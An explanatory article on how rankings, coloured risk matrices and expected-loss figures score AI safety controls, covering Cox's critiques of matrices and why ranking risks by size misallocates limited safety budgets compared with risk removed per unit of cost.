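# Relative and Absolute Scoring of Safety Controls in AI Risk Assessment

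## What safety scores measure and how the formats can disagree

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so that somebody can decide what to do about it. Engineers and hospitals have done it for decades. Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too, for harms ranging from a chatbot leaking a customer's address to a model helping an attacker write malware. The people who assess a risk often do not control the budget, so they give a score to those who do. The score may be a place in a ranked list, a colour, or a number with a unit such as pounds a year.

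An accurate score can still lead a budget holder to spend money in the wrong place. It may measure how large a risk is, or how good a control is, when the budget holder needs to know how much risk the next pound would remove. People easily confuse these three things because they use the same words ("high", "strong", "priority") for all of them.

### Risk, controls and what is left over

In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The article leaves open how to combine them. The usual answer is to multiply. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, write it as

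Risk = P(B) × (Loss | B)

where P(B) is the probability of a harmful event B and the second term is the loss to expect if B happens. The product is the expected loss. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 has an expected loss of 100, which is an average over many repetitions; in any one year the loss is 1,000 or nothing. By this measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million equals a certain loss of 1,000. Plenty of sensible people would reject that trade, particularly if the million stands for lives. Expected loss is still a natural yardstick for comparing safety spending, because it puts unlike risks into one unit.

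Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, they prefer the narrower safety definition of risk as the probability and severity of harm. They also warn against reading a capability test as a risk estimate. Such a test measures what a model can do, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on who has access, what they want and what obstacles they face.

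A safety control, or safeguard, is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The European Union has a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, lists typical controls: cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users.

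Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are taken into account. In the procedure that Jensen and colleagues describe for workplace hazards, a team first sets a baseline by judging likelihood and severity as if no controls were in place. It then adds controls one at a time and records how much each one lowers likelihood or severity. Decision makers must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice sets out a similar process for AI developers. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

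The marginal value of a control is the risk that the next unit of money or effort spent on it would remove. An excellent control can have a tiny marginal value. Suppose a misuse filter already blocks 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and an expensive retraining would raise that to 96. Suppose the same money would improve a neglected identity check from catching 10 of every 100 fake accounts to catching 60. Anyone grading the two controls as they stand would rate the filter higher, but improving the identity check may well be the better use of the money. That depends on how much harm comes through each route, which neither percentage measures.

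Phrases such as "halves the risk" can mislead in the same way, because the reduction is proportional. Halving a large risk removes far more risk than halving a negligible one.

### Scales and the arithmetic they permit

From 1932, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought they were really arguing about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed defining it as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and said that the rule determines which calculations make sense.

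On an ordinal scale, the levels are ordered, but the distances between them are unknown. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals, and low, medium and high risk is another. Any numbers that keep the order are equally valid, so a team can number the three risk levels 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 10. Renumbering doesn't change which level is the median, but it can change which item has the higher average. Suppose three reviewers rate chatbot X low, low and high, and all rate chatbot Y medium. With the numbers 1, 2, 3, X averages 1.67 and Y averages 2, so Y looks riskier. If "high" is 10 instead, the same ratings give X an average of 4, twice Y's, so X looks riskier.

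An interval scale has equal units but an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, for example, the gap between 10 and 20 degrees equals the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal units and a true zero. Money, deaths and probability are on ratio scales, where "twice as much" stays true when the unit changes, such as from pounds to pence. Multiplying a probability by a loss is therefore legitimate, unlike multiplying one ordinal level by another. Krisper (2021) observes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "low severity", but people happily do so once the words are replaced with 3 and 1.

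The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends this calculation. Project teams score the likelihood and impact of each AI risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Unusually, the guidance also gives the quantities behind the levels, so readers can check what the scores represent. Impact level 2 is a financial loss of £10,000 to £50,000, and level 4 is £200,000 to £1 million. Going from level 2 to level 4 therefore doubles the score, while the loss grows by a factor of 4 to 100. Likelihood level 2 covers 5% to 20% and level 4 covers 50% to 80%, so the same doubling represents a 2.5- to 16-fold increase in probability.

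The levels at the ends of these scales cover even wider ranges. Every probability under 5% gets a likelihood of 1, whether it is one in 25 or one in a million, and every loss above £1 million gets an impact of 5. Losing information by giving very different risks the same level is called range compression. It may matter little to a department buying an office assistant, but it would matter a great deal to anyone scoring rare disasters.

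How strictly to apply Stevens's rules is debatable. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal ratings often gives useful results, and that the error depends on how unequal the steps between ratings are. Statisticians have criticised his typology of scales since he proposed it. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. The principle behind the typology looks easier to defend. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens wanted people to use only statistics that stay the same under any equally legitimate numbering. If such a renumbering of the levels changes the top priority, that priority is a product of the numbers chosen.

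### Rankings, colours and numbers in everyday AI work

A forced ranking orders items only relative to each other and allows no ties. The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a well-known one, a top ten of risks for applications built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Prompt injection means planting instructions in a model's input so that it follows them on the attacker's behalf. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools or permissions than is safe.

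Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (August 2026) reported that practitioners rank prompt injection first although it accounts for relatively few recorded incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the list as the first edition to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. He adds that expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency, which ranks third. The ranking alone doesn't show any of this. It also doesn't show how much worse prompt injection is than the second risk, whether any of the ten risks is still harmful, or what a fix costs.

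Colours are usually absolute scores. The assessor compares each item with a fixed standard, regardless of how the other items score, so every item can be green at once. The *Responsible AI Worksheet*, a template for organisations whose staff use AI tools, has a simple version. Green means that all staff may use the tool. Amber means that the organisation has no assurance about data privacy, so staff should avoid the tool unless they are certain that no sensitive or personal data is involved. Red means that staff should not use it. The template also numbers the colours 1 to 3, but the numbers are only labels, since a red tool is not three times as dangerous as a green one. This works well enough for telling employees whether a tool is allowed.

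More elaborate versions use a risk matrix, a table that turns a likelihood level and a severity level into a risk level. The matrix in the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI* has five likelihood levels, five severity levels and three risk levels. A rare event with severe consequences and an almost certain event with insignificant consequences both count as medium risk. Each organisation decides where to draw the borders between risk levels. Jensen and colleagues describe a survey in which 99 of 100 English hospitals used a five-by-five matrix and multiplied the levels, but coloured the cells differently, resulting in 28 different matrices.

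Quantitative scores use a ratio scale. The Code of Practice accepts them alongside verbal levels and matrices, and one of its model formats pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. For example, a council might run a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. Staff estimate a 4% chance each year of a run of wrong answers costing £250,000, which is an expected loss of £10,000 a year. A better review process would cut the chance to 2% and save an expected £5,000 a year, which the council can compare with the price of the review. Under the UK toolkit's bands, the risk scores 1 × 4 = 4 both before and after the improvement.

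The 4% estimate may be little better than a guess. If the staff would have been equally comfortable with 1% or 15%, the expected loss is somewhere between £2,500 and £37,500, and reporting only "£10,000" hides that. A range would show the uncertainty, though it is less convenient than a single figure. Ziosi and colleagues caution that quantitative scores can compress uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use them to compare unlike risks or to allocate resources, and safety budgeting usually involves both.

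### Four upgrades and a budget of 10

In this invented example, an organisation faces four separate risks and could buy one safety upgrade for each. It has 10 units of money and cannot buy part of an upgrade. It rates a risk red if the expected loss is 50 or more, amber if it is at least 5 but below 50, and green if it is below 5.

| Upgrade | Chance and size of loss | Expected loss | Cost | Share removed | Amount removed | Removed per unit of cost | Colour before and after |
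|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% of 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 1.00 | red, red |
| B | 2% of 2,000 | 40 | 5 | 50% | 20 | 4.00 | amber, amber |
| C | 0.1% of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.15 | green, green |
| D | 5.2% of 1,000 | 52 | 10 | 5% | 2.6 | 0.26 | red, amber |

The cheapest pair, B and C, costs 11, so the organisation can afford only one upgrade. The four risks have a total expected loss of 193.

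A manager who starts with the biggest risk buys the upgrade for A, which uses the whole budget and lowers the total to 183. More exact measurement would not have helped, because A ranks first both in a forced ranking by size and by perfectly accurate expected loss. The figure of 100 for A is correct, but the upgrade can remove only a tenth of it.

Someone who compares the upgrades by proportional reduction chooses C, which removes 90% of the risk it targets. C is the most impressive engineering of the four, but it removes only 0.9 units of risk because the starting risk was 1 unit.

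Now suppose the board looks at a coloured chart every quarter and praises whoever turns a red square amber. Only D does that, using the full budget of 10 to lower an expected loss from 52 to 49.4, just below the threshold for red. The format causes the poor choice here, because the colours hide that A removes nearly four times as much expected loss as D, and B nearly eight times as much. The choice also depends on where the organisation set the threshold. If red started at 95, only A would change a colour. If it started at 30, only B would, and the board would praise the right purchase by luck.

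B offers the largest risk reduction per unit of cost and is the best choice. It removes 20 units of risk, twice as much as A and more than any other affordable purchase, and leaves 5 units of money unspent. Yet B's risk is only the third largest, its proportional reduction is second to C's, and its square on the chart stays amber. The organisation would also have chosen B from a forced ranking if it had ranked the upgrades by risk removed per unit of cost (B, A, D, C) instead of ranking the risks by size (A, D, B, C). Even so, ranking upgrades this way may not find the best combination when the budget covers several indivisible upgrades.

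The example shows that formats can disagree, but not how often they do, because its numbers were chosen to make the four rules disagree. Changing one number makes them agree. If upgrade A removed 96% of its risk instead of 10%, it would win on size of reduction, proportional reduction, change of colour (red straight to green) and reduction per unit of cost.

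## Mathematical flaws of risk matrices and ordinal scores

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed mathematically when a coloured matrix ranks risks in the wrong order. He assumed that the true probability and impact of every risk are known and that each risk is in the correct cell. This assumption favours the matrix, because real assessors also misjudge the inputs.

The table's vertical axis shows probability and its horizontal axis shows impact as a share of the worst possible loss, both from 0 to 1. Every point in the table therefore has an exact expected loss. Green marks the lowest risk level, red the highest and yellow anything in between. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, explains the argument step by step.

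### Which cells may be red

Cox starts with a modest requirement called weak consistency: every risk in a red cell must have a larger expected loss than every risk in a green cell. The expected losses of risks in yellow cells can overlap with those in either.

In a consistent matrix, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Points with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, since a higher impact needs a lower probability to give the same product. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so the curve through the middle of a shared edge passes through both cells. Some points in the green cell are therefore above the curve and riskier than points in the red cell that are below it. A matrix with only red and green would have to put them side by side somewhere, so a consistent matrix needs at least three colours.

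Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the left column and the bottom row. Each of these cells touches zero on one axis, so it contains risks arbitrarily close to zero, including some smaller than risks in the green corner.

The second requirement, betweenness, is that any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one passes through an intermediate colour. Otherwise a slight rise in probability and impact could move a risk straight from green to red. No two-by-two matrix can meet this requirement, because a diagonal line through its centre goes directly from the lowest cell to the highest.

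A grid cannot achieve the ideal of giving equal risks equal colours, because curves of equal risk cut through its cells. Cox's third requirement, consistent colouring, therefore applies only to red and green cells. A cell is red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. The rule for green cells is the same with high and low reversed. A cell is yellow if it lies between red and green cells or contains risks typical of both.

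Together, the three requirements make the whole left column and bottom row green and keep red out of the second column and second row. With three colours, a three-by-three matrix has only one permitted colouring, with red only in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix also has one, with red in the four top right cells. A five-by-five matrix has two, according to Krisper. Designers often fail to follow these patterns. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers in one review of that industry's matrices coloured the cells inconsistently.

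The theorem assumes that both axes start at zero and stop at a known maximum. It requires the "very unlikely but catastrophic" cell to be green. On a three-by-three matrix this is defensible, because the expected loss in that cell never exceeds a third of the worst possible loss and red starts at four ninths. But many scales, including the one in the UK Government's toolkit, have no maximum. The toolkit's cell for the lowest likelihood and highest impact, where a user would place an AI catastrophe, covers expected losses from almost zero to unlimited, so neither red nor green would be consistent there.

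### Ties, reversals and worse than chance

Even the one three-by-three colouring that the rules permit misranks some risks, because the rules only separate red from green. A risk with a probability and an impact of 0.34 each is yellow, with an expected loss of about 0.12. A risk with a probability of 0.99 and an impact of 0.32 is green, although its expected loss is about 0.32, nearly three times as much.

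Cox also finds that typical matrices can compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks "correctly and unambiguously" (less than 10%, for example). The fraction depends on the matrix and on how the risks are distributed. The colours show for certain which of two risks is larger only when one is red and the other green. If risks are spread evenly over both axes and probability is independent of impact, this happens for about 12% of pairs on the permitted three-by-three matrix and 22% on the four-by-four. If 80% of the risks are yellow and the rest are split equally between red and green, it happens for only 2%.

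Many of the other comparisons are still correct. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has both axes cut at 0.5, with low-low rated low risk, high-high rated high risk and the other two cells rated medium. With the same even and independent spread, 12.5% of pairs are guaranteed to be in the right order and 37.5% tie. About 45% are in the right order but not guaranteed to be, and about 5% are reversed. Under these conditions, ties lose far more information than reversals do.

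A reversal can still be large. On the same matrix, a risk with a probability of 0.55 and an impact of 0.05 is medium, because 0.55 is just over the category boundary. A risk whose probability and impact are both 0.45 is low. The expected loss is 0.0275 for the medium risk and 0.2025 for the low risk, which is about seven times as large.

Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that risk depends on expected loss and also on how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, which a matrix leaves out. But an aversion to large losses wouldn't justify the ratings in the two-by-two example, because the lower-rated risk has nine times the impact of the other.

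The objection is stronger against an example that Krisper takes from Cox. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the first leak medium and the second high, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. An official who worried mainly about single large spills could defend that ranking. But the matrix doesn't show whether the ranking reflects such a preference or only where the boundaries between levels happen to fall.

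Cox's harshest result is that matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. Suppose the constant is 0.75 and the matrix is the two-by-two one above. A risk with a frequency and severity of 0.375 is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.6 and a frequency of 0.15 is rated medium but has an expected loss of only 0.09. Every medium risk on this line has a smaller expected loss than every low one. So whenever two of these risks have different ratings, the matrix ranks them in the wrong order, while a random ranking would be right half the time.

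Negative correlation alone does not cause this, however. How badly the matrix misranks risks depends on where they fall in relation to the cuts. If the constant is 1.25, frequency and severity are just as negatively correlated, but the line passes through the high cell instead of the low one. Every high risk is then larger than every medium one, so the matrix correctly ranks any two risks with different colours.

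Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data. They think negative correlation between frequency and severity is common, because safety work has already made many of the most serious harms rare. Their data covered 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusion, with frequencies from Canadian records for 1987 to 1996 and severities that they judged themselves, in powers of ten. The correlation was −0.81, yet the matrix put the larger risks in the higher category. They produced a reversal only after adding invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. The real data did show range compression, with risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, all in green cells. Twelve infections are too few to show how often reversals occur elsewhere.

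### Multiplying the levels

Teams that want finer distinctions than a few colours often number the levels on each axis and multiply the two numbers. Suppose each axis has five levels, each ten times the one below. Likelihood runs from 1 in 10,000 a year at level 1 to certainty at level 5, and severity from £1,000 to £10 million. A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6 and has an expected loss of £100 a year. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores only 5 but has an expected loss of £1,000 a year, ten times as much.

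Adding the levels would have given the right order, with sums of 5 and 6, because each level stands for a power of ten and multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns of Risk Assessment*, object to adding ranks as well as multiplying them. They are right about ordinary ranks, whose spacing is unknown, but addition works here only because the spacing was fixed in advance.

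In a US Army matrix that Wall reproduces, each cell's score equals 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity level. Wall finds no explanation of the numbering or the weights. A highly likely catastrophe scores 4.0, and an almost certain event with serious consequences scores 3.8. Swapping the weights would leave the first score at 4.0 but raise the second to 4.2, reversing their order.

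Arithmetic on ordinal scores can determine how much protection a system gets. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) examines a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, a security standard for industrial control systems. In the draft's sample method, the assessor multiplies likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5, divides the product by a "tolerable" risk of 4, and converts the result into a required security level. Braband found no justification for the 4. Increasing the product from 8 to 9 raises the required level from 1, which protects against casual or accidental violations, to 2, which protects against deliberate attackers with simple means.

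If each step on the likelihood and impact scales represents a tenfold increase, a threat with likelihood 2 and impact 4 has the same expected loss as one with likelihood 3 and impact 3. But multiplying the scores gives 8 and 9, so only the system facing the second threat would need protection against deliberate attack. Braband also shows that two scenarios with the same score can differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand when the score is a typical engineering one calculated by multiplication.

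His remedy is to use the matrix without multiplying scores. The team places each threat in a cell, strengthens the relevant protection and then reassesses all the threats, because one measure may affect several of them. It repeats this until every threat is in a cell whose colour marks it as acceptable, although the team still has to judge whether each measure has done enough to move a threat into another cell.

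### Reductions that leave no trace

Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that people also use matrices to reassess a risk after adding a control, to show that the control works. Few of the 24 problems in Krisper's catalogue concern this use directly, and many, such as biased assessors and forgotten factors, can also spoil numerical estimates. The problems that matter most for scoring controls are range compression, errors at the borders between levels, and scores that don't rise and fall with the risk.

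Range compression can hide a real reduction in risk, as it did when the council halved the chance of wrong answers from its chatbot, even when the reduction is much larger than half. If one likelihood level covers 1% to 10% a year, a control that lowers the probability of a harm from 9% to 1.1% removes 88% of the risk but leaves the harm in the same cell. Borders between cells cause the opposite error, because a control that removes very little risk can still move a harm into a cell with a better colour, as upgrade D did.

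Multiplied scores change more often than colours, but the size of the change can be meaningless. Under two conditions that Krisper borrows from financial risk theory, a measure should fall by an amount that corresponds to the risk removed, and it should double when the risk doubles. For a harm of severity 5 on the tenfold axes above, lowering the likelihood from level 5 to level 4 takes the score from 25 to 20 and removes £9 million of expected loss a year. Lowering it from level 2 to level 1 takes the score from 10 to 5 and removes £9,000. Both controls lower the score by five points, although the first removes a thousand times as much risk.

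Giving two probabilities the same level can lose information even if an assessor can't tell 9% from 1.1%, because people often know the effect of a control better than they know the original risk. A security team may not know how many attackers will try to misuse a chatbot, yet find in testing that a new filter lowers the success rate of attacks from 40% to 10%. If the test attacks resemble real ones, the filter removes three quarters of the risk from such attacks, however large that risk is. This reduction is the best-measured quantity in the assessment, but a matrix can hide it by assigning the same level before and after the filter is added.

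Some methods score controls on a separate axis, which causes other problems. Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, multiplies severity by other factors, including how easily people can detect a fault. Krisper asks whether a hazard is less severe just because somebody can detect it. Detection doesn't change the severity, but it can lower the expected loss if someone then stops the harm, which is the point of monitoring an AI system. The multiplied score falls when a fault is easier to detect, even if nobody can act in time. Krisper also warns against scales that include 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero, however extreme the other factors are.

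### What the defenders get right

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them, but he did not call for abolishing them. Vatanpour and colleagues likewise want matrices to inform decisions but not determine them.

Practitioners value matrices mostly for reasons other than precision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* credits them with giving a quick view of the most significant issues and helping specialists communicate with non-specialists. It adds that a matrix can cover different kinds of harm if people can express them in common units such as money. An organisation that has done this already has much of what it needs to calculate expected losses.

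In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) answers Cox point by point from his experience as a security risk assessor. He complains that critics pick badly designed matrices, and that almost nobody uses a two-by-two one. This is partly fair, but Cox's colouring theorem covers larger grids, and the fuel example uses a published military standard. Talbot also thinks that a list of 200 risks is too long for a matrix, while 20 fit comfortably on a five-by-five one. A shorter list is easier to discuss, but it doesn't increase the share of pairs that the colours can order. Twenty risks make 190 pairs, and at Cox's 10% the matrix would order only 19 of them.

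Talbot agrees with critics of risk matrices that multiplying likelihood by consequence sets a matrix up to fail, and says that organisations can easily stop doing it. He rejects the charge that matrices misallocate money, because in the ISO 31000 process people choose treatments at a later stage, using other evidence. Cox claimed that the categories cannot support such choices, so a team that follows Talbot's advice already takes Cox's criticism into account. However, if the matrix hides a risk reduction, neither the discussion nor the later stage will recover it unless somebody records it separately. Experiments would be needed to show whether a coloured chart improves discussion, and Talbot himself says there is little research on the benefits.

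### Repairs to the grid

Jensen and Hansen describe how to colour a matrix according to Cox's rules. The designer makes the left column and bottom row green, then draws two curves of equal risk, at 0.15 and 0.40 in their example. Cells below the first curve are green, cells between the curves are yellow, and cells above the second are red. A cell that a curve cuts in two takes the colour of its larger part. The designer then checks that no green cell shares an edge with a red one. This prevents the crudest errors, but the risks in yellow cells still overlap with those in green and red cells. Jensen and Hansen also asked students to rate common risk words from 0 to 100, and used 84 of the completed surveys to choose evenly spaced labels. These labels may reduce arguments about what "unlikely" means, but they aren't probabilities.

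In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. These axes help to separate risks of very different sizes and limit ranking reversals. If every level spans a factor of ten and the team ranks cells by adding their levels, risks in cells whose sums differ by two or more are always in the right order. Risks in cells whose sums differ by one can be reversed, but by no more than a factor of ten. Axes with equal steps from zero have no such limit. Because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, a designer who sets a minimum value for the lowest level may colour a rare catastrophe red without breaking Cox's rules.

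A scale that covers a large range of probabilities with few levels needs wide levels, which are bad for scoring controls. If each level spans a factor of ten, a control can reduce a probability by almost 90% without changing its level. To make every halving visible, each level would have to span a factor of two. A scale from one in a million to certainty would then need 20 levels, and it would be simpler to write down the probability.

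*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) offers a different repair, from weather forecasting. It shows how assessing each severity level separately can hide a threat's total probability. Suppose that a probability under 10% counts as unlikely and never triggers a warning. A forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain then triggers no warning, while a forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse triggers a yellow warning. Yet the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, including an 18% chance of severe or extreme rain.

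They propose nesting the levels as "at least moderate", "at least severe" and "extreme". The forecaster gives a likelihood for each, and the highest resulting warning applies. The first forecast now has chances of 27%, 18% and 9%, which trigger at least a yellow warning. An AI developer estimating the harm from a misused model could make the same mistake by splitting the probability across several severity levels, and could fix it by nesting them.

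Taggart and Wilke also explain how to set a threshold. If missing an event is three times as bad as a false alarm, the right threshold for warning is 25%, the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. They then score forecasters with a penalty of 0.25 for each false alarm and 0.75 for each miss. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a penalty of 0.175 for forecasting above the threshold and 0.225 for forecasting below it, so they do better by forecasting what they believe. This deals with two of Krisper's complaints, that thresholds are arbitrary and that nobody checks the assessments afterwards. But this check requires observed outcomes, and while a weather service soon learns whether it rained, an organisation that rates the chance of an AI catastrophe may wait for years and learn almost nothing. Nesting doesn't fix range compression either,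 since a 12% chance and a 39% chance both still count as "possible".

### Can ordinal data do without the arithmetic?

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) tries to rank AI harms using only ordinal judgements. The researchers used 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation records a category of harm and who suffered it. The researchers ranked nine groups of people by severity, from artists and content creators (lowest) to the general public (highest). For each category of harm, they plotted severity rank against the cumulative share of cases and used the area under the curve as the score. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51.

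This score assumes equal distances between the groups because it averages their ranks, although they hold that it depends only on the groups' order and assumes nothing about the distances. The area equals the average rank minus one half, divided by the number of groups. Suppose half the cases in one category are at rank 1 and half at rank 9, while every case in another is at rank 6. The second category scores higher, 0.61 against 0.50, but the first would be far worse if harm at rank 9 were a hundred times as bad as harm at rank 6.

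Vei and colleagues also chose the order of the groups, which they present as illustrative. The ranking of harms barely changed when they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, but the score for physical harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86 when they allowed any order. The result therefore holds under small disagreements about whose suffering counts for more, but not under large ones. The score also ignores likelihood. It uses the shares within each category, so the number of incidents cancels out, and a category with five cases could outrank one with five hundred. The score describes who bears a kind of harm, but it cannot measure how large a risk is or how much of it a safeguard would remove.

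Ordinal data can support some comparisons without assuming equal steps between levels. If the share of cases at or above each severity level is never smaller in one category than in another, and is larger for at least one level, the first category has a higher average severity under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. Taggart and Wilke use the same nested levels for rain. Often neither category meets the condition for a higher average, as with the two invented categories above, and the data then don't determine which is more severe on average.

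## Why a ranked list of risks is not a spending plan

As the example of the four upgrades showed, following even a perfectly accurate ranking of risks by expected loss can waste a safety budget. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, used simulations to estimate the waste from simple formulas of the kind built into commercial risk software, which he calls risk indices. One multiplies probability by impact. Another multiplies exposure, probability and consequence, and a third multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence (roughly, the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does). He compared the risk removed by following each index with the most that the same budget could have removed.

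The conditions favoured the indices. The components of each risk were independent and evenly distributed, so they lacked the negative correlation that can make a matrix worse than useless, and buying one risk reduction never changed the value of another. Even so, the indices sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible reduction. A different index, risk reduction per unit of cost, achieved 98 to 100% of the best possible reduction at every budget level except the smallest.

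The 60% figure comes from Cox's test problems, and real portfolios could do better or worse. A ranking by size would be a perfect spending plan if every fix cost the same and removed the same share of its risk. It falls short because it leaves out differences in cost and effectiveness.

In a simple case, a very large number of risks range evenly in size from 0 to 1, and the costs of eliminating them also range evenly from 0 to 1, independently of size. An organisation that can afford a tenth of the total cost removes 19% of the total risk if it starts with the biggest risks, and 37% if it starts with the largest risk reduction per unit of cost. If it can afford half the total cost, the figures are 75% and 81%. Ranking by size still beats choosing at random, which would remove 10% and 50%. It does worst relative to ranking by reduction per unit of cost when money is tight, which is when people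 most want a priority list.

MacKenzie (2015), in *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, draws a similar lesson from Cox's work. People build risk indices for purposes such as communicating the level of risk, identifying the most serious risk and tracking changes over time. For careful decisions, MacKenzie advises using a fuller description of the risk instead of an index.

### Small budgets and large purchases

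Choosing safety controls within a budget is a form of what mathematicians call the knapsack problem. A hiker has a bag that holds a limited weight and wants to pack the most valuable set of items. In a safety budget, the items are controls, the weight of each is its cost, and its value is the risk it removes.

If the organisation can buy any fraction of a control, ranking controls by risk reduction per unit of cost gives the best possible plan, because moving a pound to a control with a lower ratio buys less risk reduction. But many controls cannot be bought in part, and then following the ranking can leave too little money to buy anything useful.

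Suppose the budget is 10 and there are two controls. A logging system costs 4 and removes 24 units of risk, a ratio of 6. A programme to secure the model against theft costs 10 and removes 50, a ratio of 5. Under the rule, the logging system comes first because its ratio is higher. The remaining 6 is too little for the security programme, so only 24 units of risk are removed when the same budget could have removed 50.

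*Knapsack Report* gives a limit on the size of this mistake, called Dantzig's bound after the mathematician George Dantzig. The best possible plan can beat the rule by at most the unspent money multiplied by the ratio of the first control that did not fit. Here that is 6 × 5 = 30, and the actual shortfall is 26. If the budget were 1,000, spread over many controls that each cost no more than 10, and the first control that didn't fit still had a ratio of 5, the shortfall would be less than 50 out of a total reduction of about 5,000 or more. This loss of about 1% at worst fits Cox's finding that the rule fails only when the budget covers very few risks.

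A simple safeguard for small budgets is to compare the rule's selection with the single affordable control that removes the most risk, and buy whichever removes more. This always achieves at least half of the best possible reduction, provided that every candidate control is affordable on its own. This is because the rule's selection and the first control that didn't fit the budget would together remove at least as much risk as the best plan, so either the selection or that one control must remove at least half as much. A team can often do better by checking every combination of controls. Twenty controls have about a million combinations, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds.

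The knapsack formulation also has a weakness, because an organisation that follows it will buy almost worthless controls as long as the budget allows. If costs and losses are both measured in pounds, an organisation that cares only about expected loss should stop spending when another pound would reduce that loss by less than a pound.

*Cyber Risk Assessment and Optimization* applies the method to a small business, using a 2020 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses and a published catalogue of security controls. The researchers compared a knapsack formulation with set covering, which selects controls to address every weakness on the list. The knapsack plans were cheaper and left less risk, so trying to cover every item on the list was the worse use of money in this case. They also found that risk falls more slowly once spending passes a certain point.

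Because of that slowdown, a team has to calculate the ratio for the next unit of spending in each programme, and recalculate it after each purchase. Suppose the first unit of money spent on monitoring removes 30 units of risk, the second removes 10 and the third removes 3, while three units spent on identity checks remove 12, 11 and 10. Monitoring removes 43 in total and identity checks remove 33, so a team that ranks whole programmes would spend all three units on monitoring. Buying one unit of monitoring and two of identity checks would remove 53.

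### Controls that do the same job

So far each control has removed a fixed amount of risk, whatever else the organisation buys, but controls can overlap. Suppose three controls cost the same and the organisation can afford two. X and Y are filters that each stop the same 30 units of harm because they detect the same kinds of request. Z is an identity check that stops a different 20. A priority list scores X and Y at 30 and Z at 20, so an organisation that follows it buys both filters and stops 30 units in total. Buying Z and either filter would stop 50. Every score on the list is correct, and dividing by cost wouldn't change the ranking because the costs are equal.

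Cox (2009) shows more generally, in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, that two common principles of risk management conflict when activities have uncertain but correlated benefits, which he thinks is common. The first principle is to choose the set of activities that brings the greatest benefit. The second is to give each activity a priority and fund them from the top until the money runs out. He says that scoring systems in homeland security, environmental management and computer security, among others, ignore such correlations and therefore tend to recommend worse choices than they could.

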